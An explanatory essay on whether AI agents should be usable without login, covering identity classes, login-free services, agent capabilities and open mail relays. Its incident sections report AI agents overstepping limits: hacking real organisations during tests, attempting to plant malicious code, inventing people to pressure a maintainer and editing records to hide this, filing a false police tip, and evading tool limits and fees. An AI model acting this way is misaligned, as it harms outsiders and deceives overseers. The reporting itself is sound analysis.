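# Should Anonymous, Login-Free Use of AI Agents Be Permitted?

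## What anonymous access to an AI agent means

An AI agent is an AI model set up to carry out multi-step tasks using tools, with little supervision. A chatbot explains how to book an appointment, while an agent opens the booking site, fills in the form and asks the user to approve the slot. Companies began selling agents to the public in 2025, and as of late 2026 agents do office work, write and run software, and shop online. Most companies that offer agents require users to log in before an agent will act, but some do not.

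A login gives the company an account it can limit, suspend or trace if an agent does harm. It also records what a person asked for and did, and it turns away people who cannot or will not hand over their details. People have had the same dispute over older parts of the internet. Operators of email servers once forwarded mail for anyone who connected, and the volunteers who run Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses, still carry strangers' traffic. Much of the argument depends on what "anonymous" and "login-free" mean, and people often use the two words interchangeably.

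### The parts of an agent

A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text in response to text. It cannot open a web page on its own, so a developer gives it a list of tools and connects it to software that can run them. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request to do something such as open a page, run code or send a message, the software does it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next call, and the loop continues until the task is done or a limit stops it.

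One such tool is ChatGPT's cloud browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a separate computer in the cloud, where ChatGPT reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms. It keeps working after the user closes their laptop. The suggested tasks include requesting quotes from businesses and updating records in accounting software.

OpenAI is the provider here, the organisation that runs the model or agent and answers users' requests. The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts is its principal. Many principals never use a provider's website, because their own software sends requests directly to the model through an application programming interface (API). Each request then carries an API key, a long secret string that shows which account to bill, so anyone who has the key can spend that account's credits. The makers of OpenCode, an open-source coding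 agent, run such a service. OpenCode's *Console models* tells users to sign in, add credits, copy a key, and use it with OpenCode or another coding agent.

The owners of the tools an agent uses may also set conditions for access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, gives models and tools a common way to connect. The owner of a calendar or a database runs an MCP server, and any agent that follows the protocol can list that server's tools and call them. The owner can choose whether to require a credential, and some owners leave a server open to the whole internet by mistake. Other tools are open on purpose. OpenClaw's *DuckDuckGo search*, part of the manual for an agent that people run themselves, describes a web search tool that needs neither a key nor an account.

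The model's provider, the owner of a tool, and the website where the agent acts may therefore each require credentials. "Login-free" normally means only that the provider doesn't require a login. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, without a provider that could require a login. OpenCode supports such local models as well as those of commercial providers. A rule about logins applies to companies that serve models to others, so it wouldn't cover people who run models themselves.

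### Identification, authentication and authorisation

Logging in involves three operations. Identification establishes who a user claims to be, authentication checks that claim, and authorisation determines what the user may do.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT's cloud browser to compare electricity plans, and the utility's website requires a login. The username identifies the customer, and the password, perhaps with a code sent to a phone, authenticates them. These details go straight into the remote browser through a secure form, and the model never receives them. The user separately controls what the agent may do afterwards in OpenAI's settings. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website, and it is designed to ask again, even on a site the user has approved, before a booking, a payment or another step that is hard to reverse.

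Authorisation does not require identification. A cinema ticket, for example, entitles its holder to a seat without naming them. OpenAI made a similar distinction in September 2026, when it let people sign in to other companies' products with a ChatGPT account. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, signing in gives the other company the user's name and email address. The user must separately permit that company's app to use their ChatGPT allowance, and can cap how much it uses.

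### Anonymous to whom

Use of an AI agent is anonymous to an observer who cannot tell which person is acting. Anonymity always depends on the observer, because the provider, the website operator, other users and the state each hold different information.

Agents that do similar work can differ widely in how much anonymity they offer. The ChatGPT cloud browser requires an account. AI browsing in Brave, a web browser marketed mainly on privacy, visits sites, compares products and fills shopping carts in an open tab on the user's own computer. Brave states that it hides the user's internet address behind a proxy (a computer that passes requests on under its own address) and that it neither logs nor keeps the conversations.

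| Observer | ChatGPT cloud browser, signed in | Brave AI browsing, no account |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Knows the account, the task and the sites visited | Receives the task; by its own statement keeps neither the conversation nor the address |
| Operator of the website | Receives a visit from a computer in OpenAI's cloud, plus any account the user signs in to there | Receives a visit from the user's own internet address, in a fresh browser profile with no saved logins |
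| Other users | Learn only what the agent posts or sends | Learn only what the agent posts or sends |
| The state | Can order OpenAI to hand over account records | Can ask the website for the address, then the internet company for the subscriber |

The login-free agent reveals less about the user to the provider than the cloud browser does, but more to the websites it visits. Brave's proxy covers only the traffic between the user and the model. When the agent fills a cart at a shop, it connects directly from the user's machine, so the shop's logs hold the user's IP address unless the user adds another layer of protection. With the cloud browser, the shop receives the visit from an OpenAI computer and may not know who sent it, but OpenAI does.

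A provider can keep detailed records of how someone uses an agent. With ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since replaced, the company kept chats, browsing history and screenshots of the pages until the user deleted them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* allowed authorised staff to view these records to investigate abuse or handle legal matters. Since September 2026, ChatGPT users have also been able to see the time, location and device of each of their sign-ins.

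The website's operator can also learn a lot about the user without the provider's help. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* suggests letting ChatGPT fill out a form on a site where the user is already signed in. The operator then receives the form from a known customer's account, but may not know that software filled it out.

### Five classes of access

Access to an agent falls into five classes, according to what the user has to show.

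In the simplest class, the user presents no credentials. For example, Brave requires neither an account nor a login to use the free version of Leo, the AI assistant in its browser. This class is technically called unauthenticated access, or login-free access when the provider offers it on purpose.

In the next class, the provider can check that a user is approved but cannot tell which approved user it is. People who pay for Leo Premium receive tokens that prove a valid subscription, and Brave says it can never connect the purchase with the use. Kagi, a paid search engine, does something similar with a technique called Privacy Pass. Subscribers lose their saved account settings in that mode, because Kagi cannot identify who is searching. Two uses that an observer cannot trace to the same person are called unlinkable. A contributor to *Kagi (Search Engine)*, a thread on the Privacy Guides forum,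 points out that Privacy Pass assumes some other tool is hiding the user's internet address. If the search company still receives the address, the token protects very little. Privacy Pass also did not yet work with Kagi's AI tools when a subscriber complained, in *Enable Privacy Pass for Kagi Assistant*, that turning it on for search switched the AI assistant off.

Pseudonymous accounts fall between anonymous and identified use. The user acts under a lasting label, often an email address, that need not lead to a legal name. With a free ChatGPT account, for example, OpenAI can connect everything the account does, and can suspend it, without knowing who the user is. One person can also have more than one account, and OpenAI's phone apps let a user stay signed in to two at once. Accounts tend to become less pseudonymous with use. ChatGPT now lets users in the United States connect their bank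 accounts, and an account opened with a throwaway email address is hardly pseudonymous once its user does so.

Under identity escrow, a user's name is hidden, but someone holds it and can disclose it through a set legal process. Car number plates work in roughly this way. Other drivers see only the plate number, but the registry knows the owner and the police can ask the registry. None of the AI services discussed here offers strict escrow. The ChatGPT cloud browser comes close from a website's point of view, because the site's operator sees OpenAI's computer and a court can ask OpenAI for the account details. The resemblance is loose, since OpenAI's staff can look up the account without a court's involvement.

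The last class is verified legal identity, in which the provider has checked who the user is. Banks work this way, and some AI companies now ask for identity documents before giving access to certain models. OpenAI's plan for academic life-science labs comes close. A principal investigator at a United States university applies on the lab's behalf, and access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for that research, requires separate approval.

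### Where the classes strain

Some cases do not fit neatly into one class. If a visitor uses a chatbot without logging in but the provider's server records their internet address, the access is unauthenticated, because the visitor presented no credential, but it is not anonymous to everyone. The address can usually be traced to an internet subscription, and the internet company can often identify the subscriber at that time, at least for a court, though this may not establish which member of the household was typing. The visitor is therefore nearly anonymous to the provider alone, but the provider and the internet company may be able to identify them together under a court order.

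A user can also present a credential and remain anonymous. Kagi subscribers in Privacy Pass mode, for example, are anonymous to Kagi as long as their IP address is also hidden. An observer therefore learns less from a credential check than it might seem, and many users overestimate how much anonymity they gain by not logging in.

The IP address of a public library computer leads only to the library. If the library requires a card to book a computer, its records may show who was using it at a given time. The library then in effect holds the user's identity in escrow, though no rules were written for that role. If anyone can walk in and use a computer without booking, the address can be traced only to the building. A reader who signs in to their own ChatGPT account at the library is still using an account known to OpenAI, whatever the IP address.

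Someone who uses a stolen API key is anonymous to the provider even though authentication succeeds. The key proves only that the user possesses it, but because it is valid and the account is in good standing, the provider treats the thief as the customer. Even if the provider has checked the customer's passport, that passport identifies the victim. The provider's records therefore link the thief's activity to an innocent person, which can be worse for an investigator than having no name at all.

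An account bought from a reseller resembles a stolen one, except that nobody reports it. A theft victim has a reason to complain because the bill arrives in their name, but a person who opened an account to sell it does not. The buyer's access is pseudonymous, since the provider can link all of the buyer's activity under one lasting label and shut the account down. This is true even if the seller passed a full identity check and the provider lists the account as verified.

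Both cases show that the five classes describe what a provider checked earlier, usually when the account opened. They don't establish who is giving the instructions now, so a provider that wants to know has to keep checking.

### What services offered without a login in late 2026

Login-free chat from a large provider dates from April 2024, when OpenAI let people in some markets use ChatGPT without an account. Willison's short blog note *OpenAI* describes trying it from a private browser window in California. The model was GPT-3.5, and OpenAI added content safeguards that blocked a wider range of requests than usual, without saying which. *You Can Now Use ChatGPT Search Without Signing In* (MacRumors, 2025) reported that OpenAI removed the login requirement for web search in February 2025. Because search is a tool, people without accounts could then trigger tool calls, though only ones that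 fetch information.

As of the start of December 2026, people can use ChatGPT without logging in in the countries OpenAI supports, including the United Kingdom and others in Europe. According to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, a logged-out visitor can have only one conversation at a time, and it lasts only for the current session in the same browser. Access may also vary by location or network, and some people have to log in before they can send a first message. Visitors without an account still have an internet address, which can affect whether they get access.

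OpenAI's two main agents are Work, for longer office tasks, and Codex, for programming. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* begins its instructions for the desktop app with signing in, and limits Work on the web and on phones to eligible paid plans. The account can be free, since *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work* lists both agents on every plan in the desktop app, and *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* confirms this for Codex. The cloud version of Codex and the cloud browser, which run on OpenAI's own computers, are not available on the Free plan or the cheap Go plan. Dots, the always-on agents OpenAI introduced in September 2026, were first available to Pro and Business Premium customers aged 18 and over.

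So a user needs only a free account, which can be pseudonymous, for an agent that acts from their own machine, but needs a paid account for one that acts from OpenAI's computers. The only reason may be that cloud computers cost money to run. But the requirement also means that when a website complains to OpenAI about an agent in its cloud, OpenAI has a payment record to go with the account.

Google is stricter with signed-out visitors. According to its *Use Gemini Apps*, they can generally use only text, to ask questions or have Gemini write something simple. They must sign in to upload files, make images, choose a model, connect Gemini to other Google services, or use the Gemini app on Android phones.

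Privacy-focused companies go further. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does not track its users, runs a chat service called Duck.ai, which it describes as free and anonymised, with no account required. TechRadar's *Duck.ai by DuckDuckGo review* explains that the company's proxy strips identifying information from conversations before the model's provider receives them. In the third quarter of 2026 DuckDuckGo made web search and image creation accessible from its home page and added free access to GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI gives to signed-in users on its free plan. People with no account anywhere can therefore use the same model as people with an OpenAI account, but without the agent around it. Duck.ai can search the web, but DuckDuckGo does not advertise any feature that can click, buy or send things for the user.

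Anyone who downloads Brave on a desktop computer can have an agent act on websites without showing Brave a credential. The agent needs no Premium subscription, and the free version of Leo, Brave's AI assistant, needs no login, as TechRadar's *Brave Leo AI review* also found. Brave introduced AI browsing in December 2025 in a test version of the browser. Since May 2026 it has been available for early testing in all versions, though users have to switch it on in the settings. The agent works in a separate browser profile and cannot open pages that a safe-browsing list has flagged, and a second model compares its planned actions with what the user asked for. Brave designed these measures mainly to protect the user from hostile websites and from the agent's own mistakes. They do less to protect websites from the user, because the second model's check will pass a harmful action if the user asked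 for it.

Brave has gone further than keeping no logs for ordinary chat. In October 2026 it announced that conversations with one open-weight model, GLM 5.3 Flash, are end-to-end encrypted and processed in a sealed part of the hardware, so Brave cannot read them. A provider that neither knows its users nor sees their requests has very few ways to notice abuse. The announcement covers chats and does not mention the browsing agent.

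The other clear candidate is OpenCode, which both writes and runs code. In December 2025 its site promised free models with "No account, no email, and no credit card". Learn OpenCode's *Free Models*, a third-party tutorial, says that the free models load on first launch with no configuration and that logging in gives higher quotas. By September 2026 the home page still advertised free models and more than 16 million developers a month, but it no longer carried the no-account promise. OpenCode probably still requires no account, but this is not certain. The price list of November 2026 has eleven free chat models. The company behind several of them may keep what users type and use it to improve its models, and Nvidia logs the use of its two for security. Another, Beam Free, is closed to 18 countries, including China, Russia and Nigeria. Without accounts, a provider presumably has to enforce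 such a rule through internet addresses.

### Two questions instead of one

"Should anonymous, login-free use of AI agents be permitted?" contains two questions with different answers: whether a user must present any credential, and whether the credential must name a person.

Brave's browsing agent requires no credential. Leo Premium requires one, but it doesn't name the user or let anyone link one use to the next. A free ChatGPT account doesn't name the user either, though OpenAI can link its uses. Only verified identity and escrow involve a name, and under escrow most observers never learn it.

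People also demand credentials and names for different reasons. A credential, named or not, gives a provider something to count and, if necessary, refuse, which is enough to limit use as long as one person cannot collect hundreds of them. A name matters afterwards, when someone wants compensation or a prosecution, but stolen keys and resold accounts show that the name on file may not identify the person responsible. Someone worried about a flood of automated requests may therefore have good grounds to require credentials and no particular need for names. If the worry is a single serious crime, a name is useful, but anyone who demands one will also have to explain how the provider knows that the person it checked is the person now giving the orders.

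## What changes when an AI can act

Whether users should have to show a credential depends partly on what they can do without one. Asking an AI for a poem uses a little of the provider's computing and affects nobody else, but a user who can have an agent send messages, spend money or break into a computer can affect people who never dealt with the provider.

### A ladder of abilities

Agentic capability is what a model can do in the world through its tools, and it falls into rough levels. At the lowest, the model only writes text. At the next, it reads public web pages. At the third, it runs code on a computer with no outside connection, where a mistake damages only that computer. Above that, it sends something out, such as a form, a post or an email. Higher still, it spends money or uses someone's credentials. At the highest level, it finds and exploits flaws in other people's software.

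The abilities are ordered by how much harm each can do to outsiders, and a product can have a higher one without having all the lower ones. Agent mode in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, can click through websites and use the accounts where its user is already signed in. But according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, it cannot run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. On sensitive sites, such as bank websites, it pauses to make sure the user is watching. Atlas also has a "logged out mode", in which the agent starts without the user's cookies and doesn't log in to any of their online accounts unless they approve. "Logged out" refers to accounts on websites and doesn't mean that the user can go without a ChatGPT account.

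### One complaint, from draft to flood

Suppose a broadband company has overcharged a customer for a year, and the customer asks an agent for help. The table shows the complaint at each step of the ladder, both for an agent that runs on the AI provider's computers, like ChatGPT's cloud browser, and for one that runs in the customer's own browser, like Brave's.

| The customer asks the agent to | Who bears the cost | Address the company sees, cloud agent | Address the company sees, agent in the customer's browser |
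|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the complaint | The provider, for computing | None | None |
| Find out where to send it | The provider; the company's server delivers a page | The provider's | The customer's |
| Add up a year of overcharges with a short program | The provider | None | None |
| Submit the company's web form | The company, whose staff read it | The provider's | The customer's |
| Submit the form 10,000 times | The company, and other customers who wait longer | The provider's | The customer's |
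| Sign in to the customer's account, pay part of the bill and complain there | The customer, if the agent makes a mistake | The provider's, with the customer's account | The customer's, with the customer's account |
| Get past a limit of one complaint each through a flaw in the website | The company, which has to investigate and repair | The provider's | The customer's |

A company that puts a complaint form on its website has accepted the work of handling a single complaint. But if an agent submits ten thousand and each takes an employee three minutes, the company has to find 500 hours of work. Filing them by hand at the same pace would also take the sender 500 hours, whereas the agent's user types one sentence.

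Sending one form and sending 10,000 are the same kind of action, so a provider that decides only which kinds of action to allow will treat them alike. To tell them apart, it also has to count how many times an agent performs each action.

The customer is hardest to identify in the middle of the ladder, where a cloud agent submits a form that doesn't require an account. Higher up, an agent may sign in to an account, which identifies the customer.

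### The argument from action

When an AI agent only prepares a form for a customer, the company that would receive it is affected only if the customer uses the agent's work. Once the agent submits the form itself, the company bears a burden it never agreed to, and the provider has helped impose it. The case for stricter rules on action than on speech has three premises: the provider's machine performs the action, the target sees the provider and not the user, and the action is easy to repeat. The usual objection is that people could do the same things by hand or with a script. If so, a rule about agents would inconvenience their users and protect hardly anyone.

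Responsibility depends partly on whose machine performs the action. When an AI drafts a letter, the customer still has to read it and decide to send it, but when a cloud agent submits a form, the provider's computer carries out the last step. The customer may have approved that step, or may have approved every later step in advance. Even if the customer could have submitted the form alone, the provider's computer is still what submitted it.

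An AI agent chooses words, pages and next steps, so its provider does more than deliver a user's messages. Phone companies and postal services carry strangers' messages too, but their customers choose every word, and few people hold them responsible for the contents. The provider is less involved when the agent works in the user's browser, where the user's computer does the clicking but a model on someone else's servers chooses what to click. No provider is involved when a user runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

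The target sees the provider instead of the user only when the agent runs in the cloud, so this premise gives no reason to restrict an agent in the user's own browser. For cloud agents, though, it is a good answer to the objection. If someone floods a company's form from home, the company can block their address. If it blocks a cloud agent's address, it may also block the provider's other customers, a problem familiar from open mail relays. A determined person could hide their address in other ways, such as through Tor, but a cloud agent hides it even for people who make no effort to. With a cloud agent, only the provider can stop one user without stopping the rest, and to do so it has to be able to tell its users apart.

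The objection is strongest against the premise that agents make the work easy to repeat, because a programmer can write a script that submits the same form 10,000 times, using far less computing than an agent would. Companies already defend against such scripts, for example by discarding duplicates. But people can use an agent without knowing how to program, and the agent can write 10,000 different complaints, each with its own tone and invented details, that would get past a filter for duplicates.

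Some evidence from real abuse suggests that AI adds more than convenience. Anthropic (2026), in a threat report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, tried to estimate how much more harm people did with AI than they would have done without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. It judged the risk to be greater across the whole course of an attack, where attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources, than in the bulk production of attack code, which worries many commentators most. Anthropic chose these cases from the abuse it had caught, so they cannot show how common such gains are.

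The objection also weakens as the actions require more skill. Almost anyone can fill in a form, fewer people can write a script, and very few can break into a well-defended network. The argument therefore gives little reason to restrict drafting or reading, some reason to limit how much an agent sends, and a strong reason to control hacking. It doesn't show that providers need users' names, since a pseudonymous account is enough to enforce any of these limits.

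### Harm that nobody asked for

The customer with 10,000 complaints wanted to cause trouble. In 2026, several agents did things to outsiders that nobody had asked them to do.

The most serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July, its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, each of which had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. The staff left the internet connection on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations.

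Seventeen of those actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, the agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

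AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, after it had gone on for three days, because data was leaving a test system through Tor. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. It caught the behaviour through general network monitoring, since nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents.

The exercise is part of the explanation. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going out of bounds, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also attributed the incident to failures of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or stay within its limits.

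Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, attempted such attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors.

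Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, found in the company's own records, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The evaluation partner that built the exercises had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. One of the four dated from January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to attack anything. That is plausible, but the cases show that an environment is sealed only if nothing can leave it, whatever the model has been told.

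Another case did not involve a hacking exercise. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes, citing Anthropic, that the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They had not forbidden submitting forms, and the model caused harm that way without using credentials or spending money.

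Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police site's records marked Claude's false tip as spam and that no one forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent time on a witness who did not exist.

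Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this with other cases, in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, got around a requirement for a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its page-fetching tool. An agent with read-only permission can therefore still end up exploiting a flaw. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

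### Would knowing the user have helped?

The users in all of these incidents were known and would have passed any identity check. One was AISI, a government body that Anthropic and OpenAI trusted enough to let it switch off their safeguards. The other, in Philadelphia, was Anthropic.

A careful maintainer, a spam filter and a security team that noticed odd traffic limited the damage. Better monitoring would have helped more, as would tighter limits on where the agents could connect and what they could send. Identity checks deter people who plan to do harm and fear getting caught, but they can't deter a user who doesn't know what the agent is doing.

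Records did help afterwards, because Anthropic could find the false tip in the test logs it had kept. A provider that keeps no conversations, as Brave describes its own practice, could not have looked for the tip ten weeks later, and the police might never have learned that a machine wrote it. But the useful record was of what the agent had done, and Anthropic could have found it just as easily under an account number as under a name.

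We can't judge from these cases how useful identity is in general, because companies found them by searching tests, where the user is always known. Similar accidents among the public would be harder to detect, and knowing the user could matter more. A provider might need to warn someone that their agent had misbehaved, or a harmed company might want compensation. We also can't learn anything from these cases about users who mean harm, who matter most on the top rung.

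### Breaking into a network

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical", its most serious level, if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. After early tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

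AISI has since run such models on Zero Energy, its hardest test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

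The attacks were cheap. UK AISI gives a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its fastest attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Very few people could do the same by hand, at any price, so the usual objection that people could do this without AI has little force here.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that members of the public would face if they made the same request, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. Even so, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

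Safeguards work better when the provider can recognise a user over time. OpenAI tested Astra with requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. The model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still got through. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests and gives its monitoring systems more context. A service without accounts would struggle to do this, since a person whose request fails can return as a new visitor and try again. A free pseudonymous account would give the provider some record of a user's past behaviour, if the user could not easily open another account.

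A login requirement would not cover open-weight models, which are close behind closed ones. UK AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, people will be able to download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. Requiring logins for the strongest hosted agents would then give defenders several months to repair their systems, but it would not permanently keep anonymous users from getting these hacking abilities.

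## Open mail relays and why they were closed

Anyone who gives orders to a cloud agent can act from its provider's internet address, much as spammers could once send email from the internet addresses of other people's mail servers. Through the 1980s and most of the 1990s, a typical mail server would forward a message from anyone to anyone. Over about ten years, administrators, software makers, internet providers and governments ended that practice without making people prove who they were before they could send email.

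### One message, step by step

Mail travels between servers under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), a fixed sequence of commands and replies. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) gives the example of a message from Smith, at a computer called Alpha, to three people at a computer called Beta. Alpha connects to Beta, gives Smith's address as the sender, and then lists the recipients one at a time. Beta replies "250 OK" for Jones and Brown but "550" for Green, who has no mailbox there. Alpha then sends the text, and Beta takes responsibility for delivering it.

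Beta can verify very little of this. *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (Lindberg, 1999) rates how far a server can trust what it learns before the message text arrives. The table adds the text.

| Step | What Beta receives | Can Beta rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | The internet address of the calling computer | Mostly |
| Greeting | The name the caller gives for itself | No, spammers often forge it |
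| Stated sender | An address for error reports | No, spammers often forge it |
| Recipient | The address where the message should go | Yes, because a false one would send the message astray |
| Message | The text, with its own "From" line | No, the sender can write anything there |

Now suppose that Alpha names a recipient at a third computer, Gamma. If Beta accepts, it connects to Gamma and repeats the same steps as the sender. This is relaying, and it is normal. A company's mail server does it whenever an employee writes to someone outside. Beta is an open relay if it will do this for anyone, even when neither the sender nor the recipient has any connection with Beta.

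Under Lindberg's rule for preventing this, a server accepts a message only if the recipient belongs to a domain it handles mail for or the caller is one of its own users, which it judges by the caller's internet address or verified host name. An open relay also accepts mail that is neither to nor from its own users, and otherwise behaves the same way. A server can apply the rule as soon as it has the recipient's address, before any of the text arrives, so the rule does not depend on what the message says or on the name the sender gives.

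### Why servers forwarded for strangers

Postel's standard already allowed a server to refuse to relay mail, just as it could refuse mail for an unknown local user, but few administrators in 1982 had any reason to. Many computers were on separate networks that could not reach each other directly, so a message between them had to pass through a relay connected to both. Postel therefore presented relaying as an important feature of the protocol.

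The network was also small. According to *History of SMTP* (Strauser, 2005), it consisted mostly of military sites, universities and company laboratories, whose operators could recognise each other. Connections were slow and often failed, and an administrator who forwarded a neighbour's mail could expect the same help when a line went down. Relaying also made up for mistakes, according to good-practice guidance from RIPE, the European network operators' forum, since a server with wrong information about where to send a message could pass it to one with better information.

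Those reasons weakened as the network improved. According to RIPE, the technical need for relaying ended with the Domain Name System, the internet's shared directory of names and addresses, which let any server look up where a message should go. But mail software still came with relaying switched on. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and publishes lists of its sources, recalls in *The return of the open relays* (2013) that administrators left it on so users could still send mail when their own server had broken down. Abuse was rare then, and equipment broke down more often than it did later.

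### How spammers used open relays

Spamhaus dates the change to around 1997, when a company called Cyber Promotions began sending advertisements on a massive scale. It first used its own servers, but after administrators around the world blocked their addresses, it sent its mail through other companies' servers without permission. The mail now arrived from the servers of innocent businesses, and Cyber Promotions kept changing relays, so blocking the last one did little good. Other spammers copied the method.

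Open relays also saved spammers money. Lindberg calculated that a 10-kilobyte message to 10,000 customers of one internet provider would take up 100 megabytes of the provider's storage. Forty such mailings would fill a 4-gigabyte disk, the state of the art in 1999. Sending 10,000 separate copies over a 28.8-kilobit phone line would have taken a spammer nearly eight hours. With a relay, the spammer sent the text once with a long list of addresses, and the relay made the copies and sent them over its own connection.

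The relay's owner paid for that connection. Spamhaus describes servers so busy with spam that their owners could not send or receive their own mail, and administrators who spent hours cleaning up. The recipients' providers also paid. *Politech members reply to John Gilmore on spam and censorship* (McCullagh, 2002) includes a letter from William Allen Simpson, who ran a small network. He wrote that carrying unwanted messages took roughly $16,000 of a $60,000 budget, before the cost of answering customers' complaints.

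Tracing a spammer through a relay was possible in principle, because each server that handles a message adds a line recording where it came from. Under Postel's standard, that line identified the sending and receiving computers and gave the date and time, but a spammer could give a false name when greeting the server. Lindberg therefore also required the caller's internet address, which an internet provider could use with the time to work out which customer had been connected. Legal action was slow even with a good record. In Lindberg's example, an American spammer uses a relay in Sweden to reach people in the United States, and the innocent relay owner would find it extremely difficult to recover damages.

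### How the relays closed

Private blocklists put the first serious pressure on operators to close their relays. Some administrators who had closed their own relays refused mail from those still open, and published the addresses through the Domain Name System so that others could do the same. A receiving server could look up the address of a connecting computer and reject the connection if the address was listed. The best-known lists included those of the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), the Open Relay Behavior-modification System (ORBS) and the Open Relay Database (ORDB).

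Mail systems that used the lists rejected all mail from a listed server, including mail that nobody objected to. When customers complained that their messages were bouncing, the administrator learned that the relay was open, closed it and asked for removal from the list. Spam Resource's *Blast from the past* (2006), by the creator of a relay list that became part of MAPS in 1999, estimates that the administrator of a server on the main MAPS list at that time could expect 30 to 40% of its mail to bounce.

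Lindberg's recommendations, which the internet's standards body published as best current practice in February 1999, required every mail server to be able to refuse unauthorised relaying and to keep records good enough to trace a message afterwards. Servers were also supposed to be able to limit their rate of mail flow. Some programs could refuse relaying only with an unofficial patch, which many administrators were reluctant to install. Developers then changed their programs so that new installations refused unauthorised relaying unless someone deliberately allowed it.

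Closing a relay created a problem for people who travelled, because a server that recognised its users by internet address would accept their mail from the office but refuse it from a hotel. Bill Stewart, another of McCullagh's correspondents, had to change the mail settings on a laptop depending on whether it was at home, at work or on another provider's line. The solution was to identify users by password instead. *Message Submission for Mail* (Gellens and Klensin, 2006) specified a separate port, normally 587, for mail from a server's own users. A port is a number that tells a computer which of its services a connection is for, and servers continued to exchange mail with each other on port 25. *Email Submission Operations* (Hutzler, Crocker and colleagues, 2007) made a login compulsory on port 587 and ruled out relaying unauthenticated mail to other domains on any port. *SMTP* (Klensin,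 2008), the protocol's revised standard, warned that simple mail programs must not assume they can relay through any server on the internet.

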